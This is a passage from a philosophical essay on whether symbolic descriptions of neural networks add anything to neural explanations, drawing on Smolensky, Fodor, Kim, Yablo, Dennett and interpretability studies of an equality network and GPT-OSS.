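Smolensky, like Fodor and Pylyshyn, thought that a network that exactly implements a symbol system would add little to a theory of thought. McGrath and Russin argue that this confuses two senses of "implement". In the strict sense, we specify every step in advance and then look for a system that carries them out. Chess is an example, because any departure from the rules makes it a different game. But psychologists rarely have such a complete specification. When they say that a network implements grammar, they usually mean it in a loose sense that leaves open which grammatical operations the network uses and how it combines words. Finding out how the network does this can therefore change the theory. McGrath and Russin accuse Fodor and Pylyshyn of using the loose sense to classify networks as implementations and then the strict sense to dismiss them.

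Studying networks can produce findings about the symbols themselves. For example, McCoy and colleagues found that counting words from both ends of a sentence fitted the vectors that language models produce at a full stop better than tree positions did. Before this result, one could have said that any successful network must implement trees, because linguists describe sentences that way.

The equality circuit is closer to chess. It has a complete specification, and we can't learn anything new about what the circuit does by studying a network that carries it out. We can still learn things that the circuit leaves out, such as how the network learns and how it fails. McCoy and colleagues mention two ways in which a neural implementation might differ from an ordinary program even if both implement a symbol system exactly. First, damage to a network often makes it only gradually worse, whereas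 a program may stop working if it loses a single line. Second, small changes to a network's weights produce small changes in its errors, and a learning procedure can use those changes to find which weight adjustments help. Discrete rules usually offer no such guidance.

### Checking whether the match is one-to-one

Two descriptions are the same description in different words only if we can translate each into the other. A many-to-one map lets us translate in only one direction. In the worked equality network, the first two hidden units have the values (1, 0) if the first two items are 1 and 0, and (0, 1) if they are 0 and 1. Both pairs of values translate to "different", so we can't work out the units' values from that word alone.

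With items of 0 or 1, we can list all the patterns that the sixteen inputs produce:

| First pair | Second pair | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Same | Different | (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| Different | Same | (1, 0, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Different | Different | (1, 0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

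The first hidden layer has nine patterns for four combinations of P and Q. So "different" is not just another name for (1, 0), since (0, 1) also means "different".

However, a reductionist can choose a better candidate. The second layer gives the first two units the same weights, so it receives only their sum. Swapping (1, 0) for (0, 1) therefore changes nothing later in the network. We can group the two patterns and describe them in purely neural terms, as those in which the two activations add up to 1. On these inputs, the sum is 1 if and only if the two items in the first pair differ. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention a similar proposal by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, that a representation in a network may be a set of points in the space of possible activations rather than a particular unit.

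The many-to-one map shows that the network has two descriptions that differ in more than vocabulary, since one distinguishes nine patterns in this layer and the other only four. This difference remains even if we call the four groups "neural". But the map does not show that P is anything more than a neural property.

Whether we can group patterns this way also depends on how the rest of the network uses them. Suppose we add a second output that depends only on the first hidden unit and indicates whether the first item is larger than the second. The patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) now have different effects. The equality rule still correctly predicts the original output, but it leaves out a distinction the network uses, so it can't be a complete description of the network under another name.

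In the second hidden layer, each combination of P and Q has exactly one pattern across these sixteen inputs. The premise of the merger is therefore true here, and we could treat "both pairs different" as a name for (0, 0, 1, 1). But this depends on the choice of inputs. If the items can be any numbers, infinitely many patterns in this layer mean "both pairs different", so we again can't translate back.

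Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation in two parts. The first is a change of coordinates, such as a rotation. Every intervention in the new coordinates has exactly one counterpart in the old ones, so a description that only changes coordinates is the neural level renamed. The second part leaves out variables or merges values such as (1, 0) and (0, 1). Because this loses information, the resulting description is no longer just the neural level renamed.

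Even a description that only renames the neural level can be useful. Decimal and binary are two notations for the same numbers, but adding a zero at the end multiplies a number by ten in decimal and by two in binary. A rotation likewise adds no facts about a network, but it can put P in a few coordinates where researchers can find and change it.

### The same symbols in different networks

A second obstacle to merging the levels is that very different systems may carry out the same symbolic procedure. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. Hilary Putnam introduced the idea in 1967 to support functionalism, which he later attacked using the example of the stone. He was arguing against the view that each type of mental state is identical to a type of brain state. If a machine, or a creature with a different kind of brain, can have the same mental state as a human, then one type of mental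 state corresponds to more than one type of physical state.

The equality networks are a possible example. In the handmade network, two particular units show whether the first pair is different, while the networks that Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained spread this information over many units. The neural counterpart of "different" across all such systems would be a long list of items, such as a certain sum in one network and a certain region of rotated coordinates in another. As McGrath and Russin explain, the argument against identity also needs the premise that such a mixed list doesn't count as a single physical type. Jerry Fodor defended this premise in 1974.

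Some philosophers have tried to avoid the problem by choosing broader neural types. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale pointed out in 1999 that neuroscientists divide the brain into areas partly by function, so two species could share a type of brain state despite physical differences. McGrath and Russin reply that this doesn't work for artificial networks, which share no anatomy with brains. If we defined the prefrontal cortex as whatever controls planning and attention, part of a network might qualify. But "prefrontal cortex" would then be an abstract type that many kinds of material could realise, which wouldn't help the reductionist.

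A reductionist can also give up on a single reduction and say that the symbolic description reduces separately in each kind of network. Temperature, for example, depends on the average energy of the moving molecules in a gas, but the radiation inside a furnace also has a temperature and contains no molecules. Few people would conclude from this that the temperature of a gas is something beyond its physics. In the same way, "different" could be one neural property in the handmade network and another in a trained network.

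This reply works well for claims about a single network. If the claim is that a particular network compares P with Q, the existence of other networks is no reason to doubt that P is a neural property of this one. But the reply has a drawback when there are many networks. Training the same design again from different random weights may produce a different code, so the "kinds" that reduce separately may be as narrow as a single trained network, or even a single stage of its training. We would then have a separate account of "different" for each kind, and none of these accounts would include the fact that changing P has the same effect on the answer in all the networks.

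The reductionist may answer that being the same symbol just means sharing this pattern of causes and effects, which requires nothing beyond each network's own activations. Someone who believes in a separate symbolic level can accept this. The two would then disagree mostly about whether a pattern shared by many networks should count as a level of its own. The answer makes little difference to a prediction about one network, but we need the symbolic description to make a claim about every network that learns the equality task, because no description in terms of particular units and weights applies to all of them.

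Researchers still have reason to study the activations, even if many different networks can realise the same procedure. Studying one realisation can teach us the rules when we don't already know them, as in the example of learning chess by watching the pieces. It can also help show whether two networks really share a procedure. Some researchers thought that the Clock and Pizza networks added numbers in quite different ways, until a closer look at their activations showed how much the two had in common. McGrath and Russin point out that philosophers on both sides have mistakenly assumed that if something has many possible realisations, studying one of them can teach us nothing about it. On their reading, Fodor and Pylyshyn reasoned that since many systems can realise the same mind, the details of any one of them are irrelevant to psychology, while Bechtel and Mundale reasoned that since studying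 the brain has clearly helped psychology, minds must not be multiply realisable.

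## Asking whether the symbolic level adds anything to the neural explanation

If P (whether the first pair matches) is more than another name for certain activations, it should contribute something of its own. But the activations already produce the network's answer, so it is hard to see what is left for P to cause. The same problem arises in the debate about mind and brain, and its best-known version is in Jaegwon Kim's 1998 book *Mind in a Physical World*. A related dispute about neural networks began in 1990, when Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued that the symbols in a tensor product representation are not really present in the network and so cannot cause anything.

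### The exclusion argument

Kim asked how a decision can move an arm if events in the brain are already enough to move it. We can ask the same about the handmade equality network. Given 1, 0, 1, 0, both pairs differ, the first hidden layer has the pattern (1, 0, 1, 0), and the output is 0, which means "yes". Did the network answer "yes" partly because the first pair was "different"? Kim's argument, applied to this case, has five premises:

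1. *Distinctness.* "Different" is not identical to any pattern of activations.
2. *Dependence.* "Different" cannot change to "same" unless the activations change too.
3. *Closure.* The activations in the first hidden layer, together with the weights, are enough to cause the answer.
4. *Exclusion.* If something is enough to cause an event, nothing distinct from it causes the event at the same time, unless the event has two independent causes. An example is a window hit by two stones at once, either of which would have broken it.
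5. *No double causes.* The answer does not have two independent causes of this kind.

It follows that "different" does not cause the answer.

Most philosophers assume closure for brains because of the success of physics, but anyone can check it for a network by arithmetic. The fifth premise also looks safe. If we take away one stone, the other still breaks the window, but if we take away the activations, P disappears too. (A network with two separate circuits that each give the right answer would be more like the window case.) This leaves the first and fourth premises.

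Kim recommended giving up the first premise wherever possible. He thought that if we can define a property by its causes and effects, then in any given system it is just whatever has those causes and effects. In the handmade network, "different" would be the property that the first two activations add up to 1, and would have the same effects as that property. This reductionist position works well for a single network. Someone who wants to keep the levels distinct has to reject the fourth premise.

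The philosopher Ned Block gave a good reason to distrust that premise in 2003. He objected that Kim's reasoning would make causal powers drain away from every level that has another one below it. A network usually runs on a chip whose voltages are enough to produce every number the chip computes, so by Kim's reasoning the activations would not cause the answer either. Kim replied that causal powers do not drain away when the higher-level state is identical to the lower-level one. If an activation just is a certain state of the chip's memory, it has all the causal powers of that state. But anyone who says this about activations must let the reductionist say it about P. The exclusion argument therefore gives us no reason to count activations as real causes while denying that symbols are.

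### Fodor and McLaughlin's objection

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991, first published 1990), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, raised a different objection to Smolensky's networks, that a tensor product vector does not contain the symbols it is supposed to be made of. They did not object to higher levels as such. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, reports that they pointed out that chemical explanations remain legitimate even if quantum mechanics is more precise.

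Fodor and McLaughlin called one expression a classical constituent of another only if "the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened", where "tokened" means actually present on some occasion. For example, you can't write *Jack loves Jill* without writing *Jack*. In the rotated code used earlier, C in first position is [2.4, 1.8] and A in second position is [−0.6, 0.8]. But to represent the pair CA, the network holds only their sum, [1.8, 2.6], so no unit has an activation of 2.4. The same sum could also come from [1, 1] and [0.8, 1.6], or from infinitely many other pairs. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that the parts are imaginary and therefore have no effects.

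Guarini has a good answer to the point about other sums. We could also cut *Jack loves Jill* into *Ja*, *cklov* and *esJill*. A computer cuts it at the spaces because its designers built it to do so, and a network's weights can likewise make it respond to one way of dividing a vector and not to others. In *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity*, Hadley (1996) similarly argues that even written symbols have their effects only through the procedures that process them, so it would be unfair to consider a network's vectors without its weights.

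The absence of separate parts is a harder objection to dismiss. Tetzlaff (2006) examines several replies to it and rejects them all in *Bee-ing There*, a dissertation that defends the classical view using evidence from honeybee navigation.

One reply, which Smolensky suggested, compares the vector to a musical chord. The notes combine into one complicated sound wave, yet a listener can pick them out. Tetzlaff answers that the waves of the individual notes are in the air and pass through one another unchanged, whereas [1.8, 2.6] can exist even if the network has never produced [2.4, 1.8]. This difference seems smaller than Tetzlaff thinks, because a loudspeaker can produce the whole chord with a single movement of its cone, without producing the notes separately, and the listener still hears each note.

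Another reply is that the parts have effects because they helped to produce the vector. Hadley argues that, by doing so, they can determine its mathematical properties. Tetzlaff objects that the same vector could arise by accident, without its parts ever having existed separately, and the rest of the network would treat it the same way. This seems right. A vector's history may explain why the network is in a certain state, but it does not affect what the network does next.

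The philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson offered a more promising reply. They argued that a constituent doesn't have to cause anything itself, as long as the fact that the vector has that constituent can play a causal role. Tetzlaff denies that it can, because two vectors that share a constituent need not share any particular physical property. But in our example they do. If we multiply the first activation by 0.8 and the second by 0.6 and add the results, every pair that begins with C gives 3:

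- CA is [1.8, 2.6], which gives 1.44 + 1.56 = 3.
- CB is [1.2, 3.4], which gives 0.96 + 2.04 = 3.

The sum is 2 for every pair that begins with B. A single unit in the next layer can compute this sum, and the method works for any code whose positions can be unbound. "Begins with C" is therefore a property of the activations that later layers can respond to, even though C has no separate vector.

Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, grants that codes without literal parts are possible, but argues that a system must unpack them before it can reason with them. He imagines little people in the head who run out of space on their blackboards and replace whole sentences with abbreviations. To draw a conclusion, they have to write the sentence out again. However, a network can do at least simple operations without unpacking. Suppose a layer without ReLU receives the activations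 *x* and *y* and computes two new ones:

new *x* = −0.96*x* + 0.28*y*, new *y* = 0.28*x* + 0.96*y*

It turns [1.8, 2.6] into [−1, 3], the code for AC. It also turns BA into AB and reverses any other pair the same way, without producing a separate vector for either letter.

Aydede, in *Language of Thought* (1997), notes that Fodor and McLaughlin hardly argue that only separate parts can have effects, and seem to regard it as obvious. He treats it as an empirical question. McCoy and colleagues have since provided relevant evidence. When they added and subtracted the vectors of individual symbols in GPT-OSS, its answers usually changed as predicted. Aydede also thinks that a network that responded to structure without having separate parts would still have a language of thought, Fodor's name for a system of symbols in the mind. If so, Fodor and McLaughlin could be wrong that only separate parts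 can have effects and still be right that the mind has a language of thought.

### Dividing cause from explanation

Smolensky published a 67-page reply in 1995. According to *What Kind of Explanation, If Any, Is a Connectionist Net?* (Green and Vervaeke, 1996), he assigned causation to the neural level and explanation to the symbolic level. McLaughlin answered only part of the reply in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture* (1997).

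The layer that reverses pairs shows why someone might make this division. Two activations and four weights cause its output, and we can use them to calculate what the layer does to any pair. But these numbers alone don't make it clear why the layer always reverses the letters. To see that, we can break the reversal into simpler operations: extract the first letter and put it in second position, extract the second letter and put it in first position, and add the results. If we write each operation as a table of weights and combine them, we get the four weights above. Tetzlaff works through the same derivation for Smolensky's networks in general. The separate letters appear in the derivation but not in the running network. Smolensky wrote that such constituents have "absolutely indispensable roles" in describing and explaining what the network does.

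Green and Vervaeke see this as a compromise between eliminativism and implementationalism. In 1991 the philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that networks leave no room for beliefs. If a network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, and all the weights contribute to every answer, no single belief is responsible for any particular answer. Smolensky replied that they were looking at the network only as a list of numbers. If we treat its activations as points in space, we can find regions that correspond to particular beliefs. But he still denied that the causes were at the symbolic level.

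Green and Vervaeke ask why symbolic explanations count as explanations if they do not give causes. Smolensky told them in 1994 that he came closest to Hempel's view, on which we explain something by deducing it. Green and Vervaeke think the problems with this view are probably fatal. The barometer is one such problem, and the two circuits for the equality task present another. We can deduce the right answer in both circuits from the values of P and Q, although one of them computes P and never uses it. A successful deduction therefore doesn't show whether P plays any part in how the circuit reaches its answer.

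In Smolensky's defence, some explanations are mathematical. In an example from the philosopher Marc Lange, a mother fails to share 23 strawberries equally among three children because 23 is not divisible by three. Martin Roth reads Smolensky's later work similarly in a comment on the blog post *Classicism, Connectionistm, and The Harmonic Mind*. On this reading, symbols belong to proofs about what networks can do and have no psychological reality of their own. The derivation of the four weights fits this description well. It explains why the layer can reverse any pair, but to explain why the network produced AC on a particular occasion, we also need to know that it received CA.

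Fodor also argued against Smolensky that even if every tree of symbols corresponds to exactly one vector, an explanation that works for the trees doesn't automatically work for the vectors. The explanation might depend entirely on the trees. Fodor is right about correspondences in general, but Tetzlaff suspects that he goes too far in this case, since the derivation is illuminating and is about the network's own weights.

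Smolensky also had a simpler option, based on his 1992 claim that "these same representations" are patterns of activation at the lower level and symbolic structures at the higher one. If a pattern and a symbolic structure are the same thing, the structure has whatever effects the pattern has. This leaves open whether it has those effects because of its symbolic properties or because of its exact activations, a question Green and Vervaeke try to answer.

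### Proportional causes

They borrow their answer from Stephen Yablo, who proposed in 1992 that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning that it includes enough detail to bring about the effect but no more. In his example, a bird pecks at a scarlet target because it is red, not because it is scarlet.

In Green and Vervaeke's example, a bolt in a bridge snaps suddenly. The shock makes the bridge swing, and it collapses. If the bolt had snapped slowly, the bridge would have survived. The bolt was made of steel, but a zinc bolt that snapped suddenly would have had the same effect. There are at least three ways to describe the cause: the bolt snapped, it snapped suddenly, or a steel bolt snapped suddenly. Yablo has four conditions for choosing between them:

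1. The cause must be *adequate*, so that the effect follows whenever the cause occurs in the circumstances. "The bolt snapped" fails, because it could have snapped slowly.
2. The cause must be *enough*, so that the effect needs no further detail. "The bolt snapped suddenly" passes, because the effect doesn't require the bolt to be steel.
3. The effect must be *contingent* on the cause, so that without the cause it would not have happened. If the bolt had not snapped suddenly, the bridge would have stood.
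4. The effect must *require* the cause, so that nothing less detailed would have been sufficient. "A steel bolt snapped suddenly" fails, because the sudden snapping would have been sufficient with a zinc bolt too.

Only "the bolt snapped suddenly" meets all four. Only one bolt in the bridge snapped, and a film of it would show no difference between its snapping and its snapping suddenly. The three descriptions differ only in what they imply about other possible cases.

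We can apply the same test to the equality network. The input is again 1, 0, 1, 0, so the second pair differs and the first two hidden units have the values (1, 0). We change only the first two hidden units and leave the units for the second pair as they are.

| First two hidden units | First pair | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | different | 0 | yes |
| (0, 1) | different | 0 | yes |
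| (0, 0) | same | 0.01 | no |

"Different" is adequate, because both patterns that mean "different" lead to "yes". It is also enough, because it doesn't matter which of the two patterns occurs. The answer is contingent on it, because "same" leads to "no". The answer requires it too, because a less detailed description, such as "the first pair is either same or different", also covers the case where the answer is "no".

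The exact pattern (1, 0) is adequate, but it fails the fourth condition, because the answer would still have been "yes" with (0, 1). Yablo's conditions therefore make "different" a better candidate for the cause of the answer than the exact activations. This reverses the expected conclusion of the exclusion argument, that the activations cause the answer and the symbol plays no causal role.

Green and Vervaeke use this reasoning to argue against separating explanation from cause. In 1993, Andy Clark suggested that beliefs can explain behaviour without causing it in any straightforward way. He compared this to saying that a match lit because it was struck, which explains why it lit without describing the chemistry of combustion. Green and Vervaeke reply that if a belief is more proportional to the behaviour than the details of the network are, it is also the better candidate for the cause.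 They say the same about Smolensky's symbols.

### Interventions on variables at two levels

James Woodward, whose account of explanation relies on interventions, has also answered the exclusion argument. He argues that when we test whether a variable has an effect, we should hold fixed only those variables that can vary independently of it. For example, we can show that a barometer doesn't affect the weather by holding the air pressure fixed and moving the needle. The exclusion argument seems to require the same test for P, in which we hold the activations fixed, change P and see whether the answer changes. But nobody can set P to "same" while the first two units stay at (1, 0), because in this network (1, 0) means "different".

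The philosopher Michael Baumgartner objected in 2009 that changing P then always changes the activations too, which have their own influence on the answer. Such a change would not count as an intervention on P alone under Woodward's original definition. Woodward later revised the definition to allow for variables that depend on one another in this way.

The revision preserves a distinction that researchers need, though it might look like a convenient exception. Under the revised test, P is a cause in the circuit that uses it, but not in the circuit that computes P without using it. Under the exclusion argument, P would cause nothing in either circuit.

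Christian List and Peter Menzies gave another version of this reply in *Nonreductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009). For them, a cause makes a difference to an effect if the effect occurs in the situations most similar to the actual one where the cause is present, and doesn't occur in the most similar ones where the cause is absent. They conclude that whether a higher-level cause excludes a lower-level one, or the other way around, depends on the system, so philosophers can't settle the question in advance.

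In the equality network, for example, suppose the items can be any numbers and the items in each pair are 0.3 apart. The network answers "yes". If the items in the first pair were 0.31 apart instead, it would still answer "yes". If they were the same, the output would be 0.003, which means "no". The answer therefore depends on whether the items in the pair are different, not on the exact activation.

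Now suppose that the items can only be 0 or 1. If the first two are 1 and 0, changing either one makes the pair match, but getting to (0, 1) requires changing both. If changing fewer items leaves a situation more similar, then the most similar situations without (1, 0) are ones in which the pair matches and the answer is "no". By List and Menzies's definition, the exact pattern now makes a difference as well as "different", so neither excludes the other.

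Yablo's fourth condition gives a different result in the second case because it requires us to consider (0, 1), even though (0, 1) is further away. So P can be a cause on these accounts, but they sometimes differ on whether the exact activations are also a cause.

### How much depends on the question

The philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall points out that proportionality depends on which alternatives we consider. If we compare (1, 0) only with (0, 0), the exact pattern seems proportional to the answer, because changing it always changes the answer. The pattern fails the proportionality test only if we also include (0, 1). We have good reason to include (0, 1) for the equality network, since ordinary inputs produce it. For a large language model, nobody can list all the patterns that matter, so a claim of proportionality covers only the alternatives researchers have tried.

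Others doubt that proportionality is a condition on causes. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober argued in 2012 that a cause described in too much detail can still be a cause. If a scarlet target makes Yablo's bird peck, its being scarlet caused the pecking, even though other shades of red would have worked too. If Shapiro and Sober are right, the exact activations also caused the network to answer "yes". This limits what Yablo's conditions can show, but it doesn't help the exclusion argument, because to defend P we need only show that it is a cause, not the only cause.

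Which cause is better also depends on the effect we want to explain. Green and Vervaeke imagine someone who decides to pour milk while neuroscientists monitor their brain. The decision is the better cause of the pouring, because many other brain states could have realised the same decision. But if the neuroscientists' machine responds only to the exact brain state that occurred, that brain state is the better cause of the machine's response, because the same decision realised by a different brain state would not have triggered it.

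We can create a similar case by adding two outputs to the equality network. One indicates whether the first item is larger than the second, and the other lights a lamp only if the first hidden layer has exactly the pattern (1, 0, 1, 0). We start again from the input 1, 0, 1, 0.

| Effect | After a change to (0, 1) | After a change to (0, 0) | Most proportional cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is "yes" | still "yes" | "no" | The first pair is different |
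| "First item is larger" | no longer indicated | no longer indicated | The first hidden unit is active |
| The lamp is on | off | off | The exact pattern |

Different effects of a single event in the network therefore have different proportional causes. Green and Vervaeke think this largely dissolves the dispute between Fodor and Smolensky, because the two were explaining different effects. Fodor wanted to know how beliefs and desires cause behaviour, while Smolensky's neural level is better suited to effects that depend on the details of a computation. Green and Vervaeke add that psychologists have never agreed on which facts psychology should explain.

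This explains only part of the dispute. Fodor and Smolensky both wanted to explain why people who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Once we know what effects different changes would have, we can use proportionality to decide how much detail to put into a cause. But we can't use it to determine whether a network will have the structure that this pattern of thought requires.

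Proportionality also doesn't show that the cause is symbolic and not neural. The exact pattern (1, 0) is too detailed, but "the first two activations add up to 1" is no more detailed than "different". On these inputs the two descriptions are true in the same cases, so they meet and fail the same conditions. A reductionist can accept all of Yablo's account and still say that the cause of the answer is a neural property, one less detailed than the exact activations.

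The symbolic description still adds to the explanation. It shows which differences between activations affect the answer, and we could not learn this from a list of the activations on one occasion. It also applies to networks that store P in other units, without requiring any causal power beyond that of the activations in each network.

Researchers can test a claim of this kind with two kinds of swap. If they replace the activations for P with those from an input where P has the other value, the answer should change. If they use an input where P has the same value but the items are different, the answer should stay the same. If it changes, it depends on something more detailed than P. Interchange-intervention accuracy usually combines both kinds of swap in one score, so reporting the two results separately is useful.

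## Judging a symbolic description that is only approximately true

The objection that symbols are either activations under another name or extras that do nothing is strongest when the symbolic description matches the activations exactly. Exact matches are rare outside small handmade networks. McCoy and colleagues, for example, correctly predicted the effect of an edit to GPT-OSS about 90% of the time. An inexact match weakens the objection, because two descriptions that make different predictions can't be the same description in different words. But a rule that is only approximately true is, strictly speaking, false, and it isn't obvious how a false rule can explain anything.

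### Newton's laws as a model for symbols

Physicists have the same problem with Newton's laws. If relativity and quantum mechanics are right, Newton's laws are wrong, yet people still use them to explain tides and falling bridges. Smolensky compared symbolic accounts of the mind to Newtonian mechanics, and accounts in terms of network units to quantum mechanics.

He called this relation refinement, to distinguish it from implementation. If a computer implements a programming language, every program in that language runs exactly as written. By contrast, quantum theory and relativity imply only that Newton's laws hold approximately in certain circumstances, and physicists can calculate how large the errors are. Newton's formula for momentum gives a value 0.5% too low at a tenth of the speed of light, and only a seventh of the true value at 99% of the speed of light.

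Smolensky concluded, as a general principle, that if a lower-level theory implies that some higher-level laws are approximately true in a certain range of circumstances, those laws can explain what happens in that range. He added that for most events in the range, no better explanation will be available, because the lower-level details are too complicated to follow.

The handmade equality network with thirteen units, for example, makes mistakes if the items can be any numbers, and we can work out from its weights when this happens. If *p* is the difference between the first two items and *q* the difference between the last two, the network answers "no" when |*p* − *q*| is greater than 0.99(*p* + *q*). Suppose both pairs differ, so the right answer is "yes", and *q* is the larger difference. The network wrongly answers "no" if *q* − *p* > 0.99(*p* + *q*), which simplifies to *q* > 199*p*.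 The rule therefore holds unless one difference is more than 199 times the other.

We can make these mistakes rarer by moving the weight of 0.99 closer to 1. The last column assumes the items are random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5.

| Weight | The network errs if one difference is more than | Errors when both pairs differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19 times the other | 6.9% |
| 0.99 | 199 times the other | 0.67% |
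| 0.999 | 1,999 times the other | 0.067% |

At a weight of exactly 1, these errors disappear, but the network then answers "yes" to everything, even when only one pair matches. So by changing this weight we can bring the network as close to the rule as we like, but we can't make it follow the rule exactly.

Limitivism is the view that networks are related to symbol systems in roughly this way. In physics, Newton's laws emerge as masses become very large and speeds very small. Smolensky suggested that symbolic rules emerge as a network gains more units, has more time to settle on an answer, or stores its memories in vectors that overlap less. He placed his view on a spectrum:

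| Position | Status of symbolic rules |
|---|---|
| Eliminativism | Folklore with no scientific standing |
| Limitivism | Approximately true, within limits that the network account determines |
| Revisionism | Exactly true, after researchers have used networks to correct them |
| Implementationalism | Exactly true already |

Some eliminativists also reject artificial networks as models of the mind, because they think such a model must describe real neurons. Smolensky complained that many of his critics recognised only the two extremes. When he rejected one, they assumed he held the other or was contradicting himself.

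His own example was a network he and a colleague built in 1984 to answer questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistor increases. Its units change their values hundreds of times before they settle. If the question has exactly one answer and the network has unlimited time, it always finds that answer, as if it contained Ohm's law. With less time, it makes more mistakes. If the question contains contradictory information, the network settles on a state that satisfies as many of the circuit's laws as possible, whereas a system of strict logical rules can deduce anything from a contradiction. Ohm's law describes what the network does under ideal conditions, but we need an account of the network itself to predict what it does under other conditions.

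### Caloric fluid

Stich's *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a comment published with Smolensky's article, makes a less flattering comparison, to the caloric theory of heat. In the late eighteenth century, Antoine Lavoisier believed that heat was an elastic fluid called caloric. The theory made increasingly accurate predictions, and Sadi Carnot still relied on it in his work on the second law of thermodynamics. But a theory based on the motion of molecules explained more and predicted better, and physicists concluded that caloric did not exist. If networks likewise predict behaviour better than symbolic theories do, perhaps we should conclude that mental symbols don't exist either.

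A false theory can still describe things that exist. Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move, but not about there being planets. Stich admits that philosophers have no agreed way of telling when a theory is so wrong that the things it describes don't exist, and calls his own verdict "a judgment call". He bases it on how different symbols are from anything in a network. In a symbolic model, someone who stops believing that a hippie touched a debutante adds a "not" to a stored sentence, and someone who learns what an echidna is gains a new symbol. In a network, either change involves small adjustments to weights throughout the network, and no identifiable part stands for the sentence or the animal.

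Smolensky replied that the history of heat supports his own view. Scientists abandoned caloric, but thermodynamics is still good science, and molecular theory explains why its laws hold. He accepted that symbols might turn out to be less solid and stable than symbolic theories assume, and thought this often happens when scientists explain one theory with a lower-level one. The laws in a symbolic description may therefore survive even if its symbols are not what people first imagined.

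Stich's argument also depended on the claim that networks have no symbols that one can change independently. The edits to GPT-OSS count against this, since researchers could usually replace one word or number in its vectors and leave the others alone. But those edits changed how GPT-OSS represented the text it was reading, whereas Stich's examples concern lasting knowledge, which a network stores in its weights, so this evidence applies to only part of his argument.

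### Patterns with errors in them

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) proposed a way to decide whether an inexact pattern is really there. Suppose an image has ten rows of 90 squares, and each row alternates between ten black squares and ten white ones. Listing the colour of every square takes 900 bits, but a short rule describes the whole image. If we change the colour of 10% of the squares at random, the rule is no longer true of the image, but we can still use it if we also list the 90 exceptions.

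The list has to be efficient. A number between 1 and 900 takes ten bits, so numbering the exceptions would take 90 × 10 = 900 bits and save nothing. But we can record the gaps between exceptions instead, and use shorter codes for the more common gaps. Information theory gives the average number of bits that the best such code needs:

900 × (0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9)) = 900 × 0.469 ≈ 422

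The rule and its exceptions therefore take about 422 bits, plus a few to state the rule, which is less than half of what the full list takes. Dennett used several levels of noise:

| Squares changed | Bits for the exceptions | Share of the full 900 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 8% |
| 10% | 422 | 47% |
| 25% | 730 | 81% |
| 33% | 823 | 91% |
| 50% | 900 | 100% |

The website Geometry Matters shows a similar result for ordinary image files. Six checkerboard images with increasing noise each take up 65 kilobytes uncompressed. After compression, the clearest takes up 1 kilobyte and the noisiest still takes up 65.

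Dennett considers a pattern real if some description of the data is shorter than listing every item, whether or not anybody has found that description. In his example of striped images with added noise, the stripes are real by this standard at 10% noise, even if no row is perfectly striped. At 50% noise, no pattern remains. A symbolic description that is right 90% of the time can therefore capture a real pattern in a network's behaviour.

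One objection is that we can divide any data into a pattern and noise in infinitely many ways. The calculation limits this freedom, because a more complicated rule has to save more bits than it takes to state. If a better rule lowered the error rate from 10% to 5%, the exceptions would take 258 bits instead of 422, so the rule would be worthwhile only if it took fewer than 164 extra bits to state. A rule that just memorised half of the exceptions would save no bits overall.

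The length of a symbolic description of a network has to include the alignment map, which translates activations into symbols. The maps that match an algorithm to almost any network essentially contain a table with an entry for every input. Even if the algorithm is short, the table makes the full description long, so such a match isn't evidence of a real pattern in the network.

But a real pattern in some data may not extend beyond that data, as with the network that seemed to follow the rule for email addresses until it accepted 25.net. A real pattern may also play no part in producing the behaviour. For example, P is a real pattern in the states of the equality circuit that computes P without using it, but P doesn't explain the circuit's answers.

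Dennett contrasts his view with that of Jerry Fodor, who would accept such a pattern as a guide to reality only if it came from a hidden process that contains the pattern in pure form, partly obscured by noise. Dennett doesn't require such a process. Researchers can investigate whether a neural network contains an exact symbolic structure with noise added, or only a tendency that looks symbolic when the details are ignored.

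### Vectors that are easier to read than the real ones

McCoy and colleagues trained a small transformer to reconstruct sentences from full-stop vectors. It reconstructed 71% of the complex sentences without error from real vectors in GPT-OSS's middle layer, and 96% from vectors produced by the fitted formula, even though its training data included none of the formula's vectors.

Their explanation is that the real vectors have only a roughly symbolic structure, and that the small transformer learned to rely on it, so it did better when the formula gave it a precise version. They see both this and the failed edits as support for limitivism. They suggest several possible limits, including more training, larger networks, greater numerical precision and less noise, but don't commit to any particular one.

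A simpler explanation is that fitting a formula removes noise. A straight line fitted to a hundred noisy measurements may be closer to the true values than the measurements are, whatever the source of the noise. The formula also has an advantage over GPT-OSS because it computes its vector from the sentence itself. If GPT-OSS retains the fifth word only weakly by the time it reaches the full stop, the formula restores that word to full strength. In that case, the 96% measures how readable the code would be if GPT-OSS stored every word equally well.

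This explanation can't replace the claim that the vectors have structure, because a formula removes noise successfully only if it preserves the right pattern. Formulas that ignored word order or used grammatical positions did clearly worse than the one that counted from both ends of the sentence. The plainer explanation does cast doubt on the ideas that the deviations are flaws and that networks would lose them as they approach some limit. At a full stop, a language model such as GPT-OSS also has to prepare for the next sentence, and it may use the part of the vector that is noise to a transformer reconstructing the last one.

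One way to check whether the deviations matter is to give GPT-OSS idealised vectors. When the researchers replaced its input vectors with ones from the best formula, its scores hardly changed on any of the six tasks, so the deviations seem to neither help nor hurt much on these tasks. The logic score didn't improve even though it had plenty of room to, since the model normally got 76% of those problems right. Its mistakes in logic therefore probably arise from what it does with the premises, not from how it stores them.

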